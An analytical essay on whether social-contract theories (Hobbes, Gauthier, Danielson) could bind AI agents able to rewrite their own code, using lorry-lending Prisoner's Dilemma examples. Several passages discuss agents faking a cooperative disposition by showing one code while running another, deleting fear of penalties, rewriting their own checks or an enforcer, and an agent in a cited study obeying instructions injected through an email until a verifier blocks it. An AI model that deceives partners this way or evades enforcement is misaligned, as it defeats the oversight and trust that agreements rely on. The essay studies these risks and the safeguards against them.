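# Could morality bind agents that can rewrite their own source code? A comparison with human social contracts

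## The question and the ideas it rests on

In moral and political philosophy, social contract theory explains moral rules as terms people would agree to live by. Its main theorists, from Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century to John Rawls and David Gauthier in the twentieth, wrote about humans, who cannot change their character simply by deciding to. But a computer program that can edit its own source code, the instructions that determine what it does, can in principle decide what sort of agent it will be.

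Suppose two programs that run warehouses for rival firms agree to lend each other a lorry on one busy day. Both firms gain if both lorries arrive, but each would gain more by receiving a lorry and sending none. Each program can rewrite its own code before that day. Even if both contain an instruction to send the lorry when they make the agreement, either can delete it a second later. A program could add another instruction that forbids the deletion, but it could then delete both. What could make the agreement hold?

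### What an agent can rewrite

Self-modification, an agent's change to its own code, can alter how the agent chooses or what it wants. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines both precisely. A policy is a rule that takes the agent's history, everything it has done and observed so far, and returns its next action. A utility function expresses the agent's preferences by giving each history a score between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to collect a high total over time. This is all that "wants" means here. In the paper's model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy, or the utility function, that it will have at the next step. An agent that doesn't modify itself chooses its current policy or utility function again.

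A warehouse program that changes its policy sends the lorry but still values only its own firm's profit. One that changes its preferences sends the lorry because it now values the rival's deliveries. Everitt and colleagues point out that for an agent that cannot modify itself, every policy is optimal under some utility function, namely the one that gives the top score exactly when the latest action fits the policy. The rival therefore cannot tell from good behaviour whether the program changed its policy or its preferences. The difference matters because a program with a new policy and its old preferences may still have a motive to change the policy back.

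An agent may also rewrite the checks on its future changes. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can replace any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the replacement raises its expected utility. The old proof searcher must therefore approve its successor, which gives some protection. An agent without such a rule could promise to adopt only changes that pass a certain test, loosen the test, and then make a change that the original test would have blocked.

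Existing systems have some of these powers. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, let a program that repairs software edit its own prompts, tools and control logic. Its success rate on 60 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. Its language model stayed the same, and each new version had to pass fixed checks, such as whether it ran and had edited only permitted parts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, built agents that can also edit the procedure that generates their modifications. The researchers still kept the language model and the evaluation fixed, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule that selects which agents produce descendants. The warehouse programs have more control over themselves than these systems do, so the question is partly about agents that nobody has yet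 built.

Humans also modify themselves, but with worse tools. The philosopher Peter Suber calls drugs and surgery crude but deep because they can alter a mind profoundly, but nobody can aim them well. Habit and education work slowly, and can entrench a way of thinking so firmly that more education won't change it. Code editing is both deep and precise. In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, Suber (2002) compares a person and a machine that each want to be rid of a craving for drink. The person knows roughly what to do but must find the will to do it every day. The machine would struggle to find which lines to change, but changing them would then be almost clerical.

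Suber cautions that a machine that wants the drink more than the reform will leave its code as it is, just as a person in that state goes on drinking. He also warns that machines may be able to edit their own code long before they understand how to use that ability, which would make experimenting on themselves about as dangerous as amateur brain surgery. The second warning is stronger now than when he wrote, because much of what today's agents do depends on the learned numerical weights of a language model, which are far harder to interpret than lines of code.

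Humans change slowly, which is partly an advantage for agreements. Someone with thirty years of honest habits will probably still have them next week, and other people can plan on that. An agent with precise control over its code could become honest at once, but its honesty today would be weaker evidence that it will be honest next week.

### Four senses of "binding"

Calling a norm binding can mean predicting that the agent will follow it. In this sense, an agreement to send a lorry binds a warehouse program if the program contains no instruction that could hold the lorry back and nothing edits the program.

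A norm may also bind an agent by being inescapable, which means that it applies whatever the agent wants. The standard example is etiquette, from Philippa Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). A rude guest breaks the rules of etiquette even if he does not care about manners, but etiquette alone may give him no reason to follow them. Foot observes that people usually suppose that moral considerations, by contrast, give everyone a reason to act.

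A norm can also "bind" an agent in the sense that the agent has a reason to follow it. A shopkeeper who would lose customers if she sold them less than they paid for has a reason to be honest, whether or not she acts on it.

Finally, an agent may owe it to someone to follow a norm. A man who borrows a ladder owes it to the lender to return it, and the lender may complain if he doesn't or tell him to keep it. An agreement alone cannot create this kind of obligation. Econlib's *of honor codes* (2012) illustrates this with Princeton University's honor code, under which students promise not to cheat. Not having made the promise would hardly excuse a student caught cheating, and the promise would have no weight without an earlier duty to keep promises. The post concludes that contract cannot be the source of all moral obligation. This leaves open that agreement settles what many duties require.

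A norm can bind an agent in one of these senses but not another. A program with no way to break a rule will follow it without owing anything to anybody, and a debtor who flees the country still owes the money. Self-modification also affects the senses differently. A single edit can change whether an agent will follow a norm. If reasons depend on preferences, an edit to the agent's preferences may also remove its reason to follow the norm. It is much harder to see how any edit to the borrower could cancel the lender's claim to the ladder. So a morality may bind self-modifying agents in one sense but not in another.

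### Why it pays to break the agreement

The warehouse case has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the following payoffs, with the first agent's number first in each pair.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
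|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the second defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting yields 1 more in both cases, so the first agent does not need to guess what the second will do. If the second cooperates with probability *p*, the first's expected payoff is 2*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 from defecting. The second agent can reason the same way, so both defect and each gets 1, though each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

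This argument depends on two assumptions. First, the numbers must already include everything the agents care about, including any fine or loss of reputation that would follow defection. Second, *p* must stay the same whatever the agent chooses. The second assumption seems reasonable for two strangers in separate rooms, but less so for programs that can read each other's source code before they act. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies this version of the game.

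If the agents can make an agreement beforehand, each has good reason to do so, since 2 is better than 1. But the agreement doesn't change the payoffs, so when the time comes to act, 3 is still better than 2. This is the compliance problem, in which an agent can gain by making an agreement and then gain by breaking it. The political philosopher Jean Hampton raised a version of this problem against Hobbes. She argued that if people's reasoning leads them to break faith with each other before there is a contract, the same reasoning will lead them to break the contract.

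Agents that can rewrite their own code could each promise to turn themselves into cooperators, but they may not keep that promise either. The essay *Moral Prisoners* points out that an agent may be tempted to claim it has changed its utility function, leave it as it was, and defect against a partner who believed the claim. An agent that does make the change may be able to reverse it before it acts. The agents therefore need a change that is real, lasts until they act, and is visible enough for the other side to rely on.

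### Two kinds of contract theory

Contractarianism, the tradition that descends from Hobbes, derives the force of moral norms from agreements that serve each party's own interests. The theorist describes what would happen if the parties failed to agree, then asks which rules each would accept to do better than that. The parties need not care about each other or already value morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, they accept moral rules because other people can hurt them and because cooperation produces more than each could produce alone. If it succeeded, the theory would answer the question "why be moral?" without relying on any moral premise. The compliance problem is hardest for this kind of theory because the only motive it relies on, self-interest, is also what makes defection attractive.

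Contractualists, who follow Immanuel Kant, hold that moral norms are those that can be justified to each person. Rawls and T. M. Scanlon are the leading modern examples. The parties in their theories already accept that they must treat one another as free and equal, and they look for principles that meet this demand. Rawls imagines them choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know the facts about themselves that would let them tilt the rules in their own favour. Contractualists can more easily explain why a cheat wrongs somebody, but they start from a moral premise that a self-interested agent may not accept.

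Both kinds of theory describe imagined parties and apply the result to real ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* (1996), the imagined agreement gives real people a reason to comply only so far as they share, or can share, the imagined parties' reasons for agreeing. Human interests and values change slowly enough for this condition to hold over the life of most agreements. An agent that edits its preferences could meet the condition when it agrees but no longer meet it by the time it has to perform.

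Several things support agreements between people who might gain by breaking them. Penalties are the simplest. If a defector must pay a fine *f*, defection yields 3 − *f* against a cooperator and 1 − *f* against a defector, so cooperation is better in both cases once *f* is greater than 1. Reputation has the same effect when news of the defection lowers later payoffs by more than 1. Conscience deters defection through guilt, though critics of contractarianism object that a theory built on self-interest can justify annoyance at one's own mistake but not remorse for wronging someone else. Mutual need underlies the other three, because people who depend on one another lose a great deal when others refuse to deal with them, at least while they are roughly equal in power and none can simply take what they want.

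Of the things that support a social contract, conscience is the one self-modification alters most directly. People acquire theirs mostly in childhood and cannot remove it by choice. A program that can rewrite its own code could give itself a sense of guilt strong enough to outweigh any gain from breaking an agreement, but it could also delete that guilt just before it had to keep its side.

### Five views

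Hobbes held that an agreement binds only when someone has the power to make the parties keep it. Gauthier argued that rational agents would make themselves moral by adopting a disposition to keep fair agreements with others they expect to do the same, because agents with that disposition can cooperate where others cannot. A rival view is that an agent should change its preferences so that it wants to keep the agreement and isn't tempted to break it. Other philosophers think that a rational agent can keep its agreements without changing itself, provided that it reasons correctly about its plans or about what others can predict of it. The last view is that morality binds every agent, whatever its code. András Kornai, who proposes morality as a restraint on artificial agents, compares such limits to the impossibility of squaring the circle with ruler and compass, which self-modifying code cannot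 overcome.

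## The view that agreements bind only when someone can enforce them

Hobbes did not always think that agreements need an enforcer. Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes’s Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, finds a simpler theory in Hobbes's early political works, in which sincerely willing a contract makes its performance physically inevitable. Deliberation works like a pair of scales, and once the scales tip, the person is no longer free to do anything else. On this theory, only people who pretend to agree can cheat.

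This is roughly true of a program that nothing can edit, but not of one that can edit itself, or of people, who can change their minds. Kiesselbach suggests that Hobbes gave up the theory partly because he feared revolt among readers who, by his own account, had already agreed to obey. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes accepts that people can break contracts they sincerely made, so he needs another reason for them to keep them.

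### Hobbes's answer to the Foole

Hobbes is most concerned with covenants, contracts in which one party performs now and the other later. Suppose the first firm lends its lorry on Monday and the second must return the favour on Friday. By Friday the second firm's program has already benefited, so it gets 2 if it sends its lorry and 3 if it doesn't. The first firm's program can predict this on Monday, so it keeps its own lorry at home and both get 1. This can happen even if neither wishes the other any harm.

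An enforcer solves both halves of the problem. The second program now has a reason to perform, so the first can rely on it and go first. *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the chapter of *Leviathan* that equates justice with keeping valid covenants, concludes that covenants become valid only once a civil power can compel people to keep them. Without that power, the first party has nothing to rely on. Hobbes's solution also requires very little of the parties, which is its main attraction for agents that can rewrite themselves. They need not like each other, share values or have a stable character, and a fine costs the same whichever version of a program's code was running when it broke the agreement.

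In the same chapter Hobbes answers a character he calls the Foole, who says there is no such thing as justice. The Foole argues that each person has to look after himself, so breaking a covenant is reasonable whenever it benefits him. He is an awkward opponent for Hobbes because both think the most reasonable actions are those that best serve a person's ends.

Hobbes replies that whether an action was reasonable depends on what the person could expect from it, so a cheat who gets away with it by luck still acted foolishly. He adds that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. Someone who breaks a covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. A group will then accept him only "by the errour of them that receive him", which he can't plan on.

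The reply in effect treats expulsion as a very large fine. Suppose a deal is worth 2 and going without one is worth 1. A known breaker who gains 1 today then loses 1 each time someone refuses to deal with him, so two refusals outweigh the gain. This deters only an agent that will need other people later. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, point out that owners can start and stop AI agents at will, so these agents may lack the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity requires. A program that its owner is about to shut down has no later deals to lose, unless the owner's reputation suffers instead.

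### Breaches that nobody sees

Hobbes's reply also covers only breaches that other people discover. Plato had raised the harder case of undetected breaches two thousand years earlier. In the *Republic*, Glaucon imagines the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible, and claims that a moral person who wore it would steal and kill just as an immoral person would. Moehler's *Contractarianism* (2020) uses the story to introduce the view that people accept moral rules only as a compromise. They would most like to do wrong without being punished, and they most fear suffering wrong without redress, so they settle for a rule that prevents both. Someone wearing the ring would not need this compromise, because they could do wrong without being caught.

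In the lorry case, a fine just above 1 is enough only if the enforcer catches every breach. If it catches a breach with probability *q* and imposes a fine *f*, the expected fine is *qf*, which must be greater than 1 to deter. The fine must therefore be above 4 at a 25% chance of detection, and above 100 at 1%. With the ring on, *q* is zero, so no fine is large enough.

An enforcer can't raise fines without limit, because it can't take more than the agent has. If the most an agent can lose is worth 20 times what it would gain from a breach, no penalty will deter the breach when the chance of detection is below 5%. Hobbes's sovereign could threaten death, which for a human is close to the greatest possible loss. Deletion may be a smaller loss to a program that has a copy of itself elsewhere.

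Kiesselbach reviews several interpreters' attempts to repair the reply. On Gregory Kavka's reading, Hobbes's agents choose rules of action rather than single acts, and they stop calculating odds when one possible outcome is a disaster. That is sensible advice for humans, who have one life and often overrate their chances of getting away with things, but weaker advice for a program that can estimate *q* accurately and survive a mistake. Kinch Hoekstra thinks Hobbes only wanted to show that it is irrational to declare openly that one will break covenants. On this reading, his argument would not address the ring.

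Kiesselbach thinks Hobbes knew he had no answer. In the 1668 Latin edition of *Leviathan*, Hobbes left out the words about the breaker declaring himself, and in neither edition does he discuss what happens if the breaker is safe. An omission is weak evidence of what an author privately thought, and Hoekstra reads the same change as a small adjustment. On either reading, Hobbes gives no self-interested reason to keep a covenant when nobody will ever find out it was broken.

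### Deleting the fear of penalties

A person who could stop being afraid of prison might commit more crimes. A program might seem able to escape every penalty in the same way, by deleting whatever makes it avoid fines and then breaking its agreements freely.

This argument is mistaken because it equates the fear of a loss with the loss itself. Suppose a breach gains the firm 1, the fine is 8, and the enforcer catches one breach in four. The expected fine is 2, so a breach loses the firm 1 on average. Deleting the program's fear changes neither the fine nor the chance of having to pay it. The edited program would break the agreement and cost the firm 1 on average. The program has to judge the edit by its current preferences, and by those it should reject the edit. This is an example of goal preservation, an agent's tendency to refuse changes to its goals because it judges them by its present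 goals.

However, fear can make people overestimate a penalty. If the fine is 3 and the chance of detection is 25%, the expected fine is only 0.75, less than the 1 gained by a breach. A nervous person may still keep the agreement because they dread being caught, whereas a program that corrected its overestimate would break the agreement. If penalties deter humans partly because people overestimate them, enforcers would need larger fines or better detection to deter agents that can correct this error in themselves.

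An agent that can rewrite its own code can escape guilt by deleting the feeling, because the feeling is all the agent loses. To work on such an agent, a penalty therefore has to take something that it values now and couldn't replace by editing itself, such as money or access to the roads.

A cleverer agent would publicly edit itself to be indifferent to penalties before anyone threatened it. Punishment uses the enforcer's resources, and an enforcer that fines agents only to change their behaviour gains nothing from fining one whose behaviour won't change. If the enforcer therefore leaves this agent alone, the agent can break its agreements without being fined. Its present preferences may then favour the edit, because it expects to keep more money if it stops minding fines, and in that case its tendency to preserve its goals won't prevent the edit.

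But the edit helps only if others can see it, and anyone who sees it has a reason to stay away. A partner who knows that fines don't deter the agent will not send a lorry first, so the agent gets 1 from mutual defection instead of the 2 it could have had. Hobbes's reply that others will expel such an agent works better here than it did against the Foole, because this agent has to reveal its edit to benefit from it. Expulsion still fails if the others can't do without the agent, for instance because it runs the only port. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes could largely ignore such indispensable agents because he thought people equal enough that the weakest could kill the strongest.

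The enforcer can also follow a fixed policy instead of deciding case by case. If it fines every breach, including those by agents that don't care about fines, an agent can't avoid fines by editing its preferences. It could fine the edit itself, or fine the firm, which has not edited its own preferences. But the enforcer has a commitment problem too, because these policies work only if the agent expects it to keep to them even when a particular fine will do no good.

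### Blocking the breach

If penalties depend on what an agent cares about, an obvious alternative is to make breach impossible. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose this in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* for AI agents that act for people or firms. They argue that legal obligations alone would not give an agent a reason to care about breaking them, and that compensation can't undo every harm. Their system therefore restricts what the agent does without constraining its reasoning.

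The agent runs inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, and can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools, such as one that books a hotel. The parties write a contract in a formal language, with clauses that must always hold and a goal that ends the job successfully. Each time the agent tries to use a tool, the Airlock computes the conditions under which that action would respect the clauses. The agent must supply a mathematical proof that those conditions hold, which a small program checks. If the proof is correct, the action goes ahead. Otherwise nothing happens and the agent gets an error message. Finding a proof may take a lot of work, but the untrusted agent does that work, and checking the proof is easy.

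In their worked example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds a fee of 300 euros until the job is done. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so the agent can't produce a valid proof. It requests a rating twice and gets a 5 both times. Later it tries to send the passport to a stranger, following instructions in an email, and to collect the fee before the visa arrives. The Airlock rejects both actions because they break the terms, so it doesn't need to recognise that the email is a trick or that the agent is being greedy.

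This example illustrates the design, but the main result is a set of theorems, which Ciliberto and colleagues also checked by computer. The theorems show that the clauses hold throughout the job for every possible agent, including a malicious one. The proof assumes nothing about the agent, so it still applies if the agent modifies itself. The agent could delete its fear, become indifferent to fines or replace all its code halfway through the job, and the Airlock would still reject the same actions.

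The guarantee holds only if the tools are described accurately and the contract expresses what the parties meant. Blocking forbidden actions also can't make an agent act. If the travel agent stops working, the family gets its money back after 30 days but has no holiday. An Airlock could prevent a warehouse program from sending its lorry elsewhere, but if the program requests nothing, the lorry stays in the yard. To be sure of getting the lorry, the other firm would need control of it beforehand, or a penalty for doing nothing.

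### How language models respond

Wyse and colleagues tested what happens when language models write their own contracts and a program enforces them. Two copies of a model play on a board of red and blue squares. Each must pay a chip of the matching colour to enter a square, but one starts with the red chips and the other with the blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each chip left over earns 5. The players can promise to pay for each other's moves but later fail to pay.

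Without contracts, the six models failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, though players may have broken some promises because they had run out of chips. In the most effective version of the contract, the players agreed which squares each would pay for, and the game transferred the chips automatically. A player who could not pay scored zero. The players' total score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time, up from 61%.

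When the players left the contract in ordinary language and another model judged which moves it covered, the figure fell to 46%. These contracts covered about as many squares, but the players proposed less than half as many further trades, apparently because they treated the contracts as sufficient. So enforcement helped when the terms were exact, but it did not make up for players relying too much on an incomplete agreement. The study mostly used one game per board and contract type, and the players could not edit themselves or tamper with the enforcer.

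*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave when they only read that an agreement has force. The researchers wrote 1,535 high-stakes scenarios structured as simple two-player games, including 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, and gave them to 15 models. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas, both sides cooperated 47% of the time, ranging from 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs, both sides defected in about 91% of cases, much as Hobbes would expect.

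They then described to six of the models five arrangements that might improve the results, including a contract with penalties for both sides, a contract that bound only the other party, and a recommendation from a trusted mediator. All five raised the share of choices that were best for the two sides together. The mediator raised it most, by 31 percentage points, and the one-sided contract least, by 3. In the game of Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve, the one-sided contract raised crashes from 6% to 38%, because the prompt told each model that the other had bound itself to swerve, so both often drove on.

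The experiment can't show that advice works better than force, because the penalties existed only in the prompt and the mediator's message named the cooperative action and recommended it. The benchmark also can't separate the effect of penalties from that of moral appeals. Cobben and colleagues wrote each arrangement in four styles, one of them moral, but the moral version of the penalty contract still mentions the penalty and adds that a breach would betray the other party's trust.

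### The enforcer and the motive

Hobbes's view explains why everyone except the enforcer keeps the agreement. The people who set up his sovereign contract with one another, not with the sovereign. The sovereign also could not bind itself, because Hobbes held that whoever can bind can also release. A second enforcer could watch the first, but a third would have to watch the second. Moehler argues in *Contractarianism: Morality, Rationality, and the Context of Choice* (2023) that an unbound sovereign makes Hobbes's contract unstable. An absolute sovereign can make any law and can eliminate its subjects, so they may live under rules that threaten the survival they agreed to protect.

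Moehler therefore does not rely on an external sovereign. He argues that prudent agents would choose a rule that first meets everyone's basic needs and then divides the rest by bargaining power. They would keep to it because free riding would threaten the lasting peace they want above all. This helps if the agents have that overriding preference. The Foole can still ask why one breach that nobody notices should threaten the peace, and an agent that can rewrite its preferences might stop putting peace first.

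Ciliberto and colleagues try to make the enforcer small enough to inspect. Both parties can examine the Airlock's software and verify that this exact version is running, so it matters less who operates it. This is an improvement on a sovereign with unlimited powers, and the Airlock has no interests of its own. But the parties still have to trust the proof checker, the isolation of the agent and the people who vouch for the tool descriptions. If the agent could rewrite the Airlock as easily as it rewrites itself, the parties would again have no reliable way to enforce their agreement.

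Even perfect enforcement doesn't explain why obeying out of fear should count as morality. The travel agent respects every clause but would cheat the family at the first opportunity. A large enough fine gives an agent a reason to keep its agreement, while an Airlock makes it keep the clauses without giving it any reason. Neither explains why the agent owes the family anything. Glaucon's account of morality as an unwilling compromise allows for this result, and Moehler defends a version of that account for societies whose members share no moral ideals. Such people may have only a common interest in peace to build on, and the same might be true of agents with very different code.

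Hobbes defines injustice as only the failure to perform a covenant, but he seems to have wanted more from a just person. Kiesselbach notes that Hobbes refuses to call a man just for a single just act done for his own apparent benefit. Hobbes writes that actions get "the relish of justice" from a rare nobleness of character, by which a person scorns to live by fraud. Someone with that character would keep covenants even if they could break them undetected. Humans can't acquire it by deciding to, but an agent that can rewrite its own code might be able to, if it had a reason to want it.

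## The view that rational agents would make themselves moral

David Gauthier argued that self-interest gives an agent a reason to want such a character. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever best serves its preferences at that moment. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with others it expects to keep them, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier has a detailed theory of which agreements are fair, but in the lorry case the fair agreement is that both firms send a lorry.

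A constrained maximiser sometimes gives up a gain it could safely take. If the other firm lent its lorry on Monday, a constrained maximiser returns the favour on Friday, even when breaking the agreement would get it 3 instead of 2, with no fine or loss of reputation. Derek Parfit, a critic of Gauthier, explains in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) that Gauthier, unlike many writers, doesn't claim that morality and self-interest always coincide. Gauthier concedes that acting morally may be worse for the agent, and that the agent may know this.

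### When constraint pays

Gauthier's argument starts from the fact that agents choose whom to deal with. Nobody will lend a lorry on Monday if they expect to be cheated on Friday. A straightforward maximiser can choose the best available act every time and still end up worse off than a constrained maximiser, because others don't offer it the same opportunities. So an agent that could choose its disposition would do better to choose constraint.

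This works only if others can tell the two kinds of agent apart. If dispositions were invisible, the best plan would be to look constrained and then defect. Gauthier assumes that agents are translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty. This gives him an answer to the ring of Gyges that Hobbes lacked. The ring hides its owner's actions, but other people may already have noticed what sort of person he is and refused to deal with him.

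In an early version of the argument, Gauthier claimed that a constrained maximiser does better because it has some chance of making and keeping agreements, while a straightforward maximiser has none. Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, points out that this chance also has to be large enough to outweigh what the constrained maximiser loses when others exploit it.

How large depends on three numbers. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser manages to exploit one. Agents meet in random pairs. Two constrained maximisers get 2 each if they recognise each other, and otherwise both defect and get 1. A constrained maximiser that meets a straightforward one gets 0 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise. Its average payoff is therefore

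*r*(1 + *p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward maximiser gets 3 when it exploits somebody and 1 the rest of the time, so its average is 1 + 2*rq*. Constraint pays when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*, which simplifies to

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | If *p* is 0.9, *q* must be below |
|---|---|---|
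| Almost 1 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.08 |

The same steps work for any Prisoner's Dilemma. If exploiting a partner yields *T*, mutual cooperation *R*, mutual defection *P* and cooperating with a defector *S*, then *p*/*q* must exceed [(*T* − *P*) + (*P* − *S*)(1 − *r*)/*r*] / (*R* − *P*). Agents that gain more by cooperating can therefore meet this condition with less accurate judgments of each other.

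Constraint is hardest to justify for the first agents to adopt it. If *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.2 and half the population is constrained, a constrained maximiser averages 1.35 and a straightforward one 1.20. If only a tenth is constrained, the averages are 0.91 and 1.04, so a self-interested straightforward maximiser would not change. The two dispositions do equally well when about 29% of agents are constrained. An agent can't easily solve this problem by trusting more readily, because that raises *q* along with *p*.

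Heath adds that besides being good at detecting dispositions, each agent must know how good the others are at it, and know that the others know this. A program that recognises a constrained partner will still defect if it doubts that the partner has recognised it. If each of two programs recognises the other 90% of the time, independently, both succeed only 81% of the time.

### Choosing a disposition by editing code

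Gauthier treats dispositions as things agents can choose. Darwall's *Rational Agent, Rational Act* (1986) quotes him as writing that a fully rational being can reflect on its standard of deliberation and change it. This is an idealisation for humans, who change slowly, and Heath complains that Gauthier never specifies how anyone would do it.

A warehouse program could do this by replacing a rule that sends the lorry when that is profitable with one that sends it when the agreement is fair and the partner seems likely to keep it. Its tendency to preserve its goals wouldn't prevent this edit, because its only goal would still be its own firm's profit, and it would predict more profit under the new rule. Constraint could also spread faster than among humans, because a developer could give the new rule to thousands of programs overnight and take them past the 29% mark together.

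The ability to edit itself also makes it easier for an agent to fake honesty. People find honesty hard to fake partly because they can't fully control the signs of it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) reviews the economic literature on such signs. In Robert Frank's model, a conscience commits a person to honesty, and imperfect outward signals let others recognise it, though selfish people may imitate them. Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson argue that successful signals attract mimics until the signals stop being informative, which may lead to a continuing cycle of new signals and new mimics. An agent that can edit what it displays could publish the code of a constrained maximiser while running something else, and could go through this cycle much faster than a human population.

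Existing labels offer little protection. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, each agent provides a card listing details such as its identity, version and capabilities, but Ao and Wu note that the card does not certify how the agent will behave.

If counterfeits are perfect, *p* and *q* are equal, so their ratio is 1. Constraint is then never advantageous, because the ratio must exceed 2 even when nearly everyone else is constrained. But if agents can verify the code that their partners are actually running, *q* falls towards zero and constraint is advantageous even for a small minority. Humans are somewhere between these extremes. Agents with editable code might be close to either one, depending on what they can prove about each other.

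### Danielson's programmed players

The philosopher Peter Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), turned Gauthier's dispositions into computer programs. He entered them in tournaments of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, where his moral players did better than their amoral competitors.

*Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994) contrasts these contests with the better-known tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Axelrod's programs played each other many times, and the winner of both tournaments was TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Danielson doesn't count TIT FOR TAT as moral, because it cooperates for the sake of later rounds. His own players are PROLOG programs that meet only once, and each can identify the other's strategy before moving.

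With this information, Gauthier's constrained maximiser becomes a simple conditional cooperator, which cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. Danielson noticed that it cooperates even with players that cooperate unconditionally, though it could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting against them. He therefore designed the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with players that would otherwise defect against it. Philipps compares the two to merchants. The conditional cooperator charges every customer a fair price, while the reciprocal cooperator charges a fair price only to customers who bargain.

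The table below uses these rules and the lorry payoffs to show what each player would earn in total if it met every type once, including its own. The totals are not Danielson's tournament scores.

| Player | Against unconditional cooperator | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Against straightforward maximiser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
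| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Straightforward maximiser | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The reciprocal cooperator comes first only because it exploits the unconditional cooperator. Without that player, the conditional and reciprocal cooperators would each earn 5 and the straightforward maximiser 3.

The reciprocal cooperator's total in the table also depends on two reciprocal cooperators cooperating with each other, which Philipps shows is not guaranteed. Each will cooperate only if the other would punish defection, so neither can safely commit first, and their rules don't determine whether they cooperate. If both defect, the reciprocal cooperator's total falls to 7, the same as the conditional cooperator's. Philipps suggests a default rule that players with the same strategy cooperate whenever that strategy doesn't determine what they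 should do. Danielson had already proposed a more restricted version of this rule.

### Whether the reciprocal cooperator is moral

Gauthier called Danielson's player a "moral monster". Danielson replied that conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators to survive, and that straightforward maximisers live by exploiting those unconditional cooperators. A society of reciprocal cooperators, he argued, would drive out both. Philipps illustrates this with Gauthier's example of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will starve.

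The example also shows what is wrong with the reply. Philipps translates the reply into human policy as eliminating careless people to reduce the income of profiteers, and says that a state following this principle would have given up as a moral entity. Even if the exploitation benefited the population, it would do nothing for the partner who sent a lorry and got none back. The reciprocal cooperator treats this partner worse than the others only because it won't defend itself, and most people would call that bullying. So the reciprocal cooperator is reliable towards anyone who can hold it to its word, but it isn't moral in the ordinary sense.

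But Gauthier is in a weak position to make this objection. He judges a disposition by how much its holder can expect to get, and in the table the reciprocal cooperator gets at least as much as the conditional one. To call it a monster, he has to rely on a moral standard that his argument was supposed to supply. Philipps offers him a partial defence, that exploitation can have hidden drawbacks. Bargaining wastes time, and Philipps cites Max Weber's view that American department stores succeeded because customers could rely on a fixed low price, a practice that originally had religious and moral motives. This defence depends on the market and does not cover a case in which the agent can recognise a harmless partner immediately and without effort.

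Self-modification would make such partners rarer. An unconditional cooperator that could edit its code would have a self-interested reason to make its cooperation conditional, because the reciprocal cooperator would then treat it fairly. Only partners that couldn't make the edit or didn't want to would remain open to exploitation, such as a program whose owner had locked its code or a person who trusts out of habit.

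Danielson later wrote, in an encyclopedia article also called *Artificial Morality*, that early researchers in the field, himself included, expected ethics to solve problems that game theorists consider impossible, such as cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. He reports that simulations commonly favour reciprocity and fairness over altruism. They don't identify one best form of reciprocity, though, and Danielson (2002) accepts in *Competition among cooperators* that a wide variety of reciprocal strategies survive evolutionary pressure. A tournament can therefore show that a disposition does well against particular opponents without showing that every rational agent would choose it.

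### Demand for an AI that cannot defect

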